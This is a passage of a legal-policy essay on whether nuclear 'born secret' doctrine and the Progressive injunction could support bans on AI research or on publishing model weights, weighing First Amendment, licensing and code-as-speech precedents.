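Their proposal refers both to agencies deciding what to classify and to frontier research being born secret, without choosing between the two. If an agency had to act first, researchers would know what they could not publish. Under a born-secret rule, researchers would have to judge for themselves whether a new idea fell into the forbidden category. That would be much harder in AI than in bomb design, which is a fairly distinct subject.

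Mark and Scher's summary of the Act's criminal ban mentions only people who intend to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Few researchers who post a paper online intend either. A law based on that clause would miss nearly everyone the scheme is meant to stop, so Congress would also need something like the reason-to-believe clause.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to be the largest obstacle to classifying research. They call an order against publishing a research paper a classic prior restraint, and they think the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage to justify one. The government could point to direct evidence of what nuclear weapons do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They found no clear precedent for restraining publication because of a speculative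 risk, even a risk to human survival. They therefore advise against blanket bans on research.

This doubt is well founded, as the early history of fission shows. The graphite measurements that American physicists held back may have mattered a great deal to the German program, but nobody in 1940 could have proved to a court that publishing them would surely cause direct and immediate damage. It would be similarly difficult to prove this about a paper on a better way to train AI models.

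Mark and Scher treat the release of weights separately, as a matter for licensing. Their models are the agencies that approve aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. A developer would have to show that a model was safe before publishing its weights or selling access to it, and the regulator could also control training. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights at all. In case it does, they would build in the safeguards that courts require when officials license speech:

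- clear standards for approving or refusing a license;
- a prompt decision;
- a right to go to court;
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

Mark and Scher believe the government could justify such a system with a less certain danger than it would need for an injunction. Their main authority is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving "material support" to designated terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Court allowed the government to forbid this without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a dangerous model would likewise give violent groups resources they lack. They think the comparison works for biological weapons, but they also think some courts might find the danger of losing human control over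 AI too abstract.

On the question of certainty, *Holder* helps proponents of a ban, but it concerned assistance to organizations the government had named. A developer who publishes weights offers them to everybody, mostly people with no connection to terrorism, and the Court did not consider a ban on publishing to the whole world.

They also want Congress to exempt the new regulator from much of the usual review and public comment, because AI develops faster than agencies can write rules. The exemption may be necessary, but it would make the system harder to defend as carefully limited.

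In practice, a born-secret law for weights could work much like a licensing law. The Atomic Energy Act keeps information secret until officials release it, much as Mark and Scher's system would keep a model unpublished until officials approve it. But a licensing law could still let a developer discuss the model or show it to outside researchers, while secrecy rules like the Act's would limit access to people with clearances. The Act also sets no deadline for deciding whether to release information and does not require the government to justify keeping it secret.

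*Progressive* supports a flat ban more directly than it supports a licensing system. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright ban would come close to a classic prior restraint. A government defending a ban would need Warren's ruling much more than one defending a license with prompt review.

### Who has proposed nuclear-style secrecy

Detailed proposals for nuclear-style secrecy over AI seem to be rare. Mark and Scher offer one, while Zhang and Henderson argue only that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover nuclear information in models. Officials and investors have compared AI with nuclear weapons much more often, but usually without proposing a secrecy law.

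The best-known story of an official threatening such a ban comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fortune (2024) reported that, on a podcast that July, he described a conversation with the Biden White House. He said officials told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research had vanished, and that the government could do the same with AI. According to Andreessen, who said he was quoting verbatim, they would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

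His business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave a milder version in The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (February 2026). Horowitz recalled arguing that AI is mathematics, so restricting models would mean outlawing mathematics. He said an official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. The official in this version claimed the power but did not threaten to use it.

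In both accounts, somebody in the White House cited nuclear secrecy as a precedent for AI, which is quite plausible. However, the two men run the same firm, so their accounts are not independent, and Andreessen told the story while explaining why they were endorsing Donald Trump. Neither account identifies the speaker. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes the podcast's list of officials they had met, including Jeff Zients, the chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, but that doesn't show either man made the remark. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disputed Andreessen's description of meetings with the administration, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration*.

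The remark was an exaggeration. Restricted Data is a broad category, but it doesn't cover most of physics, and officials have released much of what it once covered. The secrecy also came from an act of Congress, and there is no similar act for mathematics. The remark, if accurate, was about research, not publishing weights.

More recently, Antipov (2026) told Russian readers that American officials had come up with a radical way to bring civilian developers under control. He presented a remark from a speech by the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, as support for the export controls on Anthropic. His July 2 article, *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, draws on AFP's June 30 story, *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* (2026).

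Ratcliffe made the comparison in one sentence of a speech to an Amazon conference in Washington. In the CIA's published text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), he recalled discussing frontier models with the president's advisers and thought it would not be misplaced to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Most of the speech is about getting new technology into the CIA faster. The text does not mention Anthropic, export controls or model weights, or propose a secrecy law. AFP quotes the sentence in slightly different words, so Ratcliffe may have departed from the text.

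The Commerce Department imposed the export controls more than two weeks before Ratcliffe's speech, but an AI-generated summary, OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), wrongly states that the government imposed them in response to the danger he had described. Ratcliffe's remark is good evidence that senior officials find the nuclear comparison natural, but it is not evidence of a plan to classify AI.

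The comparison has become common enough to attract criticism. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Some supporters of the analogy also draw on a different part of nuclear law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes to treat AI as the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Government agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for models, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies.

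## The view that the doctrine is unconstitutional or should stay confined to nuclear weapons

Critics of *Progressive* argue either that Judge Warren was wrong and born secrecy violates the First Amendment even for hydrogen bombs, or that secrecy may be acceptable for bombs but Congress should not extend it to AI models. If the first claim is correct, the case is useless as a precedent. Under the second, a government lawyer could still cite the case but would have to explain why a model resembles a bomb design.

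### Secrecy without an official decision

Morland and his editors at The Progressive wanted to test the Atomic Energy Act in court. Morland (2005) said in a symposium talk that this was one of his reasons for telling the secret, and that the editors had promised to fight censorship up to the Supreme Court and to defy the Court if they lost. The magazine, edited by Erwin Knoll, called the Act's secrecy provision "astonishingly broad and vague" and objected that it covered more than the government's own information.

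As Goodale pointed out before the hearing, the government's theory did not require it to show that anyone had classified Morland's information or leaked it. Even the legal debate over WikiLeaks concerned leaked information. The National Constitution Center's *Do You Want to Know a Secret?* asks what protection the First Amendment gives public employees who leak classified information and people who then spread it. By his own account, Morland did neither, which is why Restricted Data (2015), a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, considers the case the Act's worst intrusion into public life.

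The rule has strange results for private citizens. Someone who works out a weapon idea alone is not allowed to show it to a colleague to check whether it is right. Morland thinks the Act covers even false ideas, because nobody has declassified them. The rule can also affect people who wrote nothing. The court ordered Morland to name the last known recipient of every copy of his manuscript, including friends he had stayed with overnight, and the FBI went to question the people on his list.

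Mary Cheh, a law professor at George Washington University, subtitled her 1980 article on the case "Waking to the Dangers of Government Information Controls". As the title suggests, she wrote about the danger in the Act itself, which would remain even if Warren had judged Morland's article correctly.

The best reply is that Congress did decide, openly and in 1946, that one subject was unusually dangerous. A category that a legislature sets in advance may be harder to abuse than an official's power to classify documents. The Act also punishes people for disclosing information, not for thinking of it, and only when they have reason to believe that harm will follow.

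This fairly answers the complaint that nobody decided anything. But Congress restricted a subject without considering whether any particular page was dangerous, so every new idea in that subject starts out forbidden. Under ordinary First Amendment law, the government must justify each restraint. The Energy Department's 1998 rule requiring a senior official's signature helps in practice, but the department could repeal it.

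### Fair notice

People must be able to know what a criminal law forbids. In a brief that DeVolpi and colleagues quote, news organizations asked how anyone could get "fair notice" under the Act, since prior publication did not mean that officials had declassified the information. They mentioned Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down on March 28, 1979. Restricted Data includes data on using special nuclear material to produce energy, so a reporter covering the accident had some reason to worry about violating the Act.

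Scientists had the same complaint in the 1940s. Critics urged the Atomic Energy Commission to publish detailed lists of what was not restricted, because researchers feared that publishing any finding might be a crime. In Morland's case, a classification official identified 36 paragraphs of his manuscript as containing secrets, but the public version of the official's affidavit still omits the type of secret for eleven of them. Morland wrote those paragraphs but can't tell what is secret about them.

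The government's strongest authority against the vagueness challenge is *Gorin v. United States* (1941), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Espionage Act even though its phrase "relating to the national defense" could cover almost anything. The Court found the law clear enough because it required intent or reason to believe that the information would be used to hurt the United States or help a foreign nation, and so applied only to people acting in bad faith. The Atomic Energy Act has a similar requirement, and a court could uphold it for the same reason.

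But a bad-faith requirement would probably have protected The Progressive too, since few people seriously accused its editors of wanting to help a foreign power. According to the Kirkus Reviews notice of Morland's 1981 memoir, their lawyers also argued that a writer who used only public sources could not fairly be held to have had reason to believe that publishing would cause harm. Warren apparently inferred the reason to believe from the article itself, and so gave up the protection that had made the Espionage Act acceptable in *Gorin*.

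The Federation of American Scientists notes that courts have repeatedly upheld the Espionage Act's bans on disclosure, including in a 2006 ruling in *United States v. Rosen*, the prosecution of two pro-Israel lobbyists. But the judge read the law strictly and required proof of bad faith where the defendants had passed on information rather than documents. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009. The reason-to-believe requirement is therefore a good answer to the vagueness objection only if judges take it seriously. If they do, a similar clause in an AI law would not cover most developers, because they publish weights without wishing anyone harm.

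### Evidence the defendants could not see

Critics also object to Warren's reliance on secret affidavits. Morland reports that officials issued 45 special security clearances to the defense's lawyers, typists and experts, and another 23 to court personnel, including four judges. The three defendants refused clearances, which they thought would amount to permanent gag orders, so their lawyers could not tell them what the government was saying. Morland calls the public hearings a show trial for the press and says the real trial took place behind closed doors.

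DeVolpi and his co-authors compare this with the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the government executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The sentencing judge accepted the government's account of how important the secrets were and blamed the couple for the Korean War. In 1954 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, testified that the data in their case was "of minor value", and added that he would never say so publicly. The comparison is limited because the Rosenbergs were tried for espionage, but their case shows a judge relying on an official estimate that a well-placed official did not believe.

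Seven of the defense's experts, including Ray Kidder, already had clearances, so the defense was not helpless. A court also probably could not hear evidence about a real weapon secret in public without revealing it. The procedure seems less unfair to the magazine than Morland suggests, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the case as a precedent, because a later judge reading the public record cannot check whether the evidence justified the injunction.

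### The damage to debate

Knoll told the court that nuclear secrecy kept people from judging policy on arms control, federal spending, workers' safety and the environment. Morland argued in an affidavit, quoted by DeVolpi and colleagues, that secrecy intimidates critics even when there is no real secret. He cited J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who had said that responsible people don't offer an opinion when someone else knows the truth and they don't.

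DeVolpi and his co-authors give the example of the hydrogen bomb, which they think a public debate might have delayed. In October 1949 a committee of scientists advised the Atomic Energy Commission not to develop it, and two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light". The government declassified the committee's report only in 1974. DeVolpi and his co-authors may be right about the delay, but the report was the government's own document and officials could have kept it secret under the ordinary rules, so the example is an argument against nuclear secrecy in general rather than born secrecy in particular.

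Their example of the nuclear test ban is better. After the Soviet Union dropped a major objection to a ban in 1977, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger and the directors of the two weapons laboratories reportedly spent an hour and a half trying to talk President Carter out of the ban. They argued, among other things, that the United States had to keep testing its weapons to be sure they worked. Citizens who wanted to check that claim had to understand something about how the weapons were built. Schlesinger and one of the directors, Roger Batzel, later swore affidavits against Morland's article.

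The Justice Department replied that technical information about nuclear weapons would "do nothing to enhance political debate". It could have pointed out that the debate on testing went ahead anyway, with three weapons experts, including a former director of Los Alamos, publicly disputing the need for tests. But all three had worked for the laboratory. If only people with clearances can challenge the government on a technical question, the government has considerable control over who can criticize it.

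Not everyone who feared nuclear war approved of what Morland did. The Christian Science Monitor's 1981 review, *A bomb that backfired*, called him an "epistemological terrorist" who might have done their cause a "monstrous disservice". DeVolpi and his co-authors themselves thought the government should protect data that only a costly program of nuclear tests could supply, which they distinguished from ideas that a competent physicist could deduce.

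That distinction is sensible, but it helps opponents of an AI ban less than one might expect. A model's weights come from an expensive training run, and nobody can deduce them from library research. That makes them more like test results than like Morland's article, except that a private company paid for them.

The government has also become more restrained about publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* describes a book by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the original hydrogen bomb. Energy Department reviewers asked for extensive changes but left the decision to Ford and did not try to stop the book. Ford had tried hard not to reveal anything still secret, so this was an easier case than Morland's.

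### Truthful information, lawfully obtained

A line of Supreme Court cases protects people who publish true information they obtained legally. The Court decided *Smith v. Daily Mail* on June 26, 1979, while the injunction against The Progressive was still in force. Two West Virginia newspapers had used police radio and interviews at the scene to learn the name of a 14-year-old accused of shooting a classmate. A grand jury indicted them under a state law for printing it. The Court ruled for the newspapers, holding that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance, except to serve "a state interest of the highest order".

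*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) went further. Someone illegally recorded a phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania, and a radio host who had no part in the recording played the tape on the air. The Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, even though the host had reason to know the recording was illegal.

If Morland used only public sources and lawful interviews, he had a better claim than the radio host. But the exception for interests of the highest order is a problem for him, because preventing a nuclear attack is surely such an interest, and neither case involved anything nearly as dangerous as a weapon. *Daily Mail* helps the critics most on the question of whether the restriction works. The West Virginia law applied only to newspapers, and three radio stations had already broadcast the boy's name, so the Court thought the law did not achieve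 its purpose. By the summer of 1979, The Progressive could make a similar argument about the reports on the library shelves at Los Alamos.

These cases would do little to help a developer who wants to publish weights. The developer makes the weights rather than obtaining them from someone else, and it is unclear what it would mean for weights to be truthful. A researcher who publishes test results showing that a model can help people make a pathogen has a much stronger claim, because the results are facts about something that matters to the public.

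*Bartnicki* might help someone who reposts weights that another person stole, but probably not much. Two of the six justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, wrote separately that they were ruling narrowly, partly because the call included a threat of violence, which made it a matter of unusual public concern. A person who reposts stolen weights, by contrast, is mostly passing on something to use.

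### One military device and a general-purpose tool

A person could reject all these objections to nuclear secrecy and still oppose extending it. Quist describes the two Atomic Energy Acts as the only American statutes that set up a program to restrict the spread of information. Opponents of extension can argue that Congress made one exception, for nuclear weapons, and that judges should be slow to treat it as a general principle.

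The government also controls some private ideas outside nuclear weapons. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm national security. But the office acts on one patent application at a time, so an official has looked at the invention before it becomes secret. The 1980 report by the U.S. Congress on private ideas found that no court had ever reviewed a secrecy order and that nobody had tested the law under the First Amendment.

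The government came close to extending secrecy to cryptography in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing work on it. National Security Agency director Bobby Inman convened a panel that considered asking Congress for a new law. The agency decided that a law was politically infeasible and instead asked researchers to submit their papers for voluntary review. The arrangement lasted about a decade, then collapsed as businesses and ordinary people found more uses for cryptography.

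AI models already have far more uses than cryptography did, while a hydrogen bomb design has only one. Governments developed the hydrogen bomb, but private companies train most AI models. When Congress made bomb designs secret, hardly anyone outside the government had a use for them. A ban on publishing a popular model's weights would interfere with many lawful projects.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the Act also covers nuclear power, and Congress relaxed it in 1954 partly to help that industry. This history mostly favors the critics, because near-total secrecy became unworkable once the information had ordinary commercial uses, and it lasted much longer for weapon designs, which had none. Supporters of a ban can answer that Congress relaxed the law without abandoning it.

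Their better answer is that a narrow law could exempt most models. It might apply only when tests showed that a model gave serious help with weapons capable of killing huge numbers of people. Even if the law banned publishing a model's weights, the developer could still sell access to the model, and people could still download less dangerous ones.

This largely answers the argument from lawful use, but two problems remain. A model that is unusually good at biology is likely to be good at other things too, so a law aimed at a few dangerous models would tend to cover the ones researchers most want to examine. Outside researchers would also need the developer's permission to study these models, which resembles the complaint about the test ban that only people approved by one side could check that side's claims. Congress could reduce this second problem by guaranteeing researchers access, which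 the Atomic Energy Act does not do for critics of nuclear policy.

### The argument that models are protected speech

Some lawyers think a ban on publishing weights would raise First Amendment problems whether or not the nuclear precedent stands. Paradis (2024) makes this argument about weights themselves in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Strict scrutiny requires a law to serve a compelling government interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

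Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, separates the software that runs a language model from the weights. The software is a set of instructions, and he thinks courts can review limits on it under a more lenient standard. The weights are data that represent a huge collection of human speech, and the developer chose what to include and how much each part should count. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts, he notes, would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated selecting and arranging other people's speech as expression, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis concludes that the law should protect a model trained on speech at least as well as it protects the speech itself.

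This is persuasive against a law that tells developers what political outlook a model should have, but less so against a law about help with weapons. *NetChoice* protects editorial choices, but a developer usually has not chosen to make its model good at designing pathogens and would often be glad to remove the ability. Paradis also points out that laws restricting expression for national security have sometimes survived strict scrutiny. He mainly objects to rules based on a model's size or design, which would restrict many harmless models.

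In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes technology regulation, bases his argument on the rights of people who use AI. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so it does not matter whether a machine can be a speaker. One of his best examples is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which struck down a law requiring people to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Another is *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a city had punished a bookseller for having an obscene book in his shop. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only books they had checked, and that the public would lose access to lawful ones.

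Barthold is writing about what models say, but his argument partly applies to publishing weights, because a person who cannot download a model cannot run it privately and read its answers. Courts may not accept even his main point. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds and said the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case settled, so no appeals court reviewed that view.

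Even if readers have such a right, it is not absolute. Barthold relies on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which protected a man who kept obscene films at home. In a footnote, the Court declined to rule on laws against possessing material that could be used to injure the United States, and said there might be compelling reasons for them. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court upheld a law that threatened to cut off a platform with about 170 million American users, citing Congress's concern about a foreign government collecting their data. Barthold thinks the *TikTok* decision was an embarrassment.

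The government would argue that a ban on dangerous weights, like the TikTok law, has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. That argument would be more believable if the law relied on tests of what a model can do than if it let officials decide which subjects were too sensitive. In *Lamont*, the government singled out certain ideas and made them harder to get. By contrast, a person who could not download a dangerous model could still find the same ideas in books or other models, though not always the same practical help.

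## The view that weights are not speech, so the precedent is not needed

Judge Warren accepted that his injunction restricted speech, because Morland had written an article for people to read. Several lawyers argue that weights are different, because their main use is to make a computer do something. On this view, a ban on releasing weights is not a prior restraint, because it regulates conduct, much like a ban on selling an unsafe drug. The government would then not need to rely on *Progressive*, which is a weak precedent.

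### Instructions to a machine

In early 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment. They relied on court decisions that treat source code, the text of a program as a programmer writes it, as speech. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, disagreed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He put the source code of a toy model next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert cannot tell what the weights mean by looking at them.

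Rozenshtein thinks code has a weaker claim to protection the more its function outweighs its use in communication. He doesn't claim there is a sharp line between speech and function, but he thinks weights are well on the unprotected side. He considers the objection that weights are like scientific data, since the raw output of a DNA sequencer is also unreadable. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

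A few months later, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defended SB 1047, the California bill on advanced models, on similar grounds, although its authors disagreed about whether the bill was a good idea. It pointed out that no human writes weights, because training produces them, and no human can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as expressive when someone means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. Posting weights usually fails both parts of that test. Michel Paradis's argument that developers express themselves by choosing the training data partly answers this objection, but people would have to run the model to notice the choice.

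Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, a conference presentation, also conclude that releasing weights is conduct. They distinguish weights from a model's answers, which people may have a right to receive. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable assets that someone might steal or misuse. This last point gives their conclusion little support, because the master copy of an unreleased film is also worth stealing and is still speech.

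Mark and Scher compare a model to a skyscraper. Its plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, but the First Amendment doesn't protect the elevator shafts and fire exits. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. If they are right, the government could block the release of weights without relying on *Progressive*, but the case would still matter for secrecy about research.

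This argument relies heavily on the fact that nobody can read weights, which can't be enough by itself. A digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers that nobody reads, and a law against posting it would plainly restrict speech. Rozenshtein similarly thinks that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though its machine code is not speech, because people have a right to play it. He says the same right might sometimes protect people who want to run a model, but that most of them use models over the internet and don't need the weights.

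The argument depends on what happens when a computer uses the file. A song conveys what a musician wanted to express, but the Lawfare article argues that a language model's answers are not any human's expression, since a model can say countless things that neither its developer nor its user had in mind. That is a reasonable position in an unsettled dispute about AI outputs, but someone who rejects it will probably not accept the conclusion about weights either.

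### Encryption and DVDs

Around 2000, three federal appeals courts considered whether computer code is speech. The cases depend partly on the difference between source code and object code, the version that computers run and people rarely read.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. Export rules required a license, and the State Department refused permission for both the source code and a paper describing the method. A divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), holding that the rules worked as a licensing scheme for publication. The panel thought that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It gave no opinion on object code, because the record contained nothing about how people might use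 it to express themselves.

The court withdrew the panel's opinion less than five months after issuing it. Its order of September 30, 1999, also titled *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), granted a rehearing before a larger group of judges, but the rehearing never took place. Rozenshtein writes that the government settled and let Bernstein post the code, while a later appeals court describes the rehearing as moot. Either way, the opinion has no legal force, though other judges still cite it.

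In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption source code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people also can't read. The court did not strike down the export rules restricting such posts, but sent the case back for a lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient of the two main standards for laws that burden speech.

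*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted its source and object code online, and film studios sued under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit held that both kinds of code were speech when one programmer shared them with another. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an injunction against posting them, because the law targeted what the program could do, not any idea it conveyed.

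*Corley* is in some ways a better precedent for a ban on weights than *Progressive*. An appeals court upheld an order keeping a technical file off a website, although the only harm was that people might copy films. The studios did not have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. But the program only unlocked DVDs, and the court would have faced a harder question if people had also used it to write letters and study chemistry, as they do with AI models.

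### Printable guns

The closest modern case to *Progressive* began in 2013, when Cody Wilson of Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted the design of a pistol that people could make almost entirely with a 3D printer. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department asked the company to take the files down, saying that posting them required an arms export license. The company complied, then sued the department in 2015.

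*The Right to Share Arms?* explains that the trial judge refused the company's request for an injunction against the Department because the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest in its constitutional rights. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), two of the three Fifth Circuit judges agreed. They reasoned, as *An Early Look at How Courts Think About Exporting* describes, that an injunction could harm security permanently because a file remains online forever once posted, whereas the harm to the company from waiting would be temporary.

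This is almost the same as Warren's disparity of risk argument and has much the same weakness. The dissenting judge, Edith Jones, found the Department's security claim badly lacking. Judges who wanted the full court to rehear the case objected that the supposedly temporary harm had already lasted years. Lawfare noted that the majority did not decide whether the files were speech or whether the export rules were a prior restraint.

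The Fifth Circuit only declined to stop the Department from enforcing its rules, though Rozenshtein describes it as upholding an injunction against distributing the files. There was no such injunction. The difference matters because in 1979 the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop the magazine. An agency's demand kept the files off Defense Distributed's website for about five years, ten times as long as the injunction against The Progressive lasted. The Department settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but another federal judge soon blocked online distribution.

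That year New Jersey made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns to people in the state who are not licensed manufacturers. The company sued again and lost. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the judges held that the First Amendment can cover code but does not cover "purely functional code". A person who wants protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. The court listed several things to consider:

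- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating, and with whom;
- the purpose of the code;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The company had described its files only in general terms and turned down a chance to add details, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the files were speech or addressing prior restraint. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for code. The court did leave room for protecting expressive code, but it also put the burden on companies to show that their code qualifies.

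The court's comparison to navigational charts fits weights fairly well. Other courts have held that the First Amendment does not cover these charts, even though they convey information, because a pilot relies on a chart much as he would on a compass. Similarly, someone who downloads a model usually wants to use it rather than read the file.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit considered the code's function too early. According to the petition, the First Amendment applies if code communicates anything to people, and the code's function matters only when a court decides how much regulation to allow. The court in *Junger* took this approach. The petition also reports that a federal judge in Florida adopted the Third Circuit's test two weeks after the decision.

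According to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Court asked New Jersey to respond, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. The petition was still pending in early December. A ruling for Defense Distributed would make it much harder to argue that a ban on weights needs no free-speech review, though it would not necessarily make such a ban unconstitutional.

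### What the code cases leave open

People often cite these cases for more than the courts decided. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats "longstanding First Amendment protections for code as speech" as a real barrier to restricting published weights. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told the government that the First Amendment limits its power over the publication of open models. That may turn out to be right, but none of the four disputes involved weights. The *Bernstein* opinion concerned source code and was withdrawn, *Junger* did not strike anything down, Corley lost, and no appeals court has decided whether Defense Distributed's files are speech.

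The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected, but Mark and Scher write that it declined to protect object code and use this as support for leaving weights unprotected. The court in *Corley* later treated object code as speech when programmers shared it with each other. A developer could argue that engineers who exchange weights are doing the same thing.

### Publishing weights for research

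The main objection to the functional view is that publishing weights lets researchers study a model and discuss what they find. If a researcher claims that a model has a hidden flaw, other researchers may need the weights to check. The *Bernstein* panel valued source code for a similar reason, since cryptographers used it to test ideas and review each other's work.

Rozenshtein takes his reply from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticized *Junger* in 2000. Kerr pointed out that the best way to explain how a new padlock works is to hand someone the lock and let them take it apart, but that doesn't make the lock speech. Robbing a bank is also a good way to teach someone how to rob one, and the robbery isn't speech either. If an object counted as speech whenever people could learn about it by examining it, everything would be speech. Researchers would also remain free to publish papers about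 a model even if they could not publish the model.

Kerr's reply defeats the claim that all weights are speech because somebody might study them. It is less convincing when a university group trains a small model to demonstrate an idea and publishes the weights with its paper. That group is communicating with other researchers, and the weights are part of its evidence. Under the Third Circuit's test, the group would have a much better claim to protection than a company that releases its flagship model for millions of people to use as an assistant.

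This could complicate a ban, because the two releases would be equally dangerous if the models were equally capable. Anyone can run weights that a researcher posted for peer review. A court might therefore find that the First Amendment applies to the researcher's release but still allow the restriction because of the model's capabilities.

### What each answer would mean for a ban

If weights are not speech, Congress could regulate their release much as it regulates drugs or aircraft. A court would normally ask only whether the law was a rational way to pursue a legitimate goal, and the government would not have to prove that any particular release would cause a disaster. The government would still need a new statute, and Congress could not use the law to suppress opinions. The Lawfare article agrees that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

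The functional view fits poorly with the theory that the Atomic Energy Act already covers some models because releasing their weights discloses nuclear secrets. To rely on both, a government lawyer would have to argue that the weights contain enough information to violate the Act but communicate nothing for purposes of the First Amendment. A judge might find that combination a little too convenient, although both claims could be true, because a statute can define "data" more broadly than the Constitution defines speech.

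If weights are speech in the same way as Morland's article, the government would face the heavy presumption against prior restraints, as it did in 1979. A court would again have to decide whether an act of Congress makes any difference and whether a likelihood of serious harm is enough to overcome that presumption. *Progressive* would be one of the few rulings on the government's side.

A court might well choose a middle course and treat weights as partly expressive, as *Junger* and *Corley* treated code. It would then probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and to restrict no more speech than necessary. The Lawfare article argues that a law like SB 1047 would survive this test. It compares such a law to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year, which would be valid even though it stopped protesters from burning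 effigies. The article predicts a different result if regulators rejected every developer's safety certificate without reading it.

The government would have the most difficulty showing that its interest is unrelated to speech. This is fairly easy for a model that can break into computers by itself, because the harm comes from what the machine does, as it did with the DVD program. It is harder if the fear is that a model will explain how to make a pathogen. The harm then depends on a person reading the explanation and acting on it, as did the harm the government feared from Morland's article.

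In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court applied a stricter standard than intermediate scrutiny to a law that generally regulated conduct, because the plaintiffs would have violated it by communicating a message. The government could answer that a developer who posts weights hasn't told anyone how to make a pathogen, since the model produces instructions only if a user later asks for them. This is a good answer, but the government would still be banning the release because of the information people might get from the model.

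## Whether published weights do the kind of harm the judge found

If weights count as speech, even partly, the government will have to show that publishing them does serious harm. Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin found, in findings 15 to 21, that Morland's article would speed up other countries' hydrogen bomb programs, that the damage would be immediate and irreparable, and that nothing already in print was as complete. The government would want similar findings about a model. Current evidence supports some of them for cyberattacks and others for biological weapons, but not yet all of them for either.

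### Severity, causation and speed

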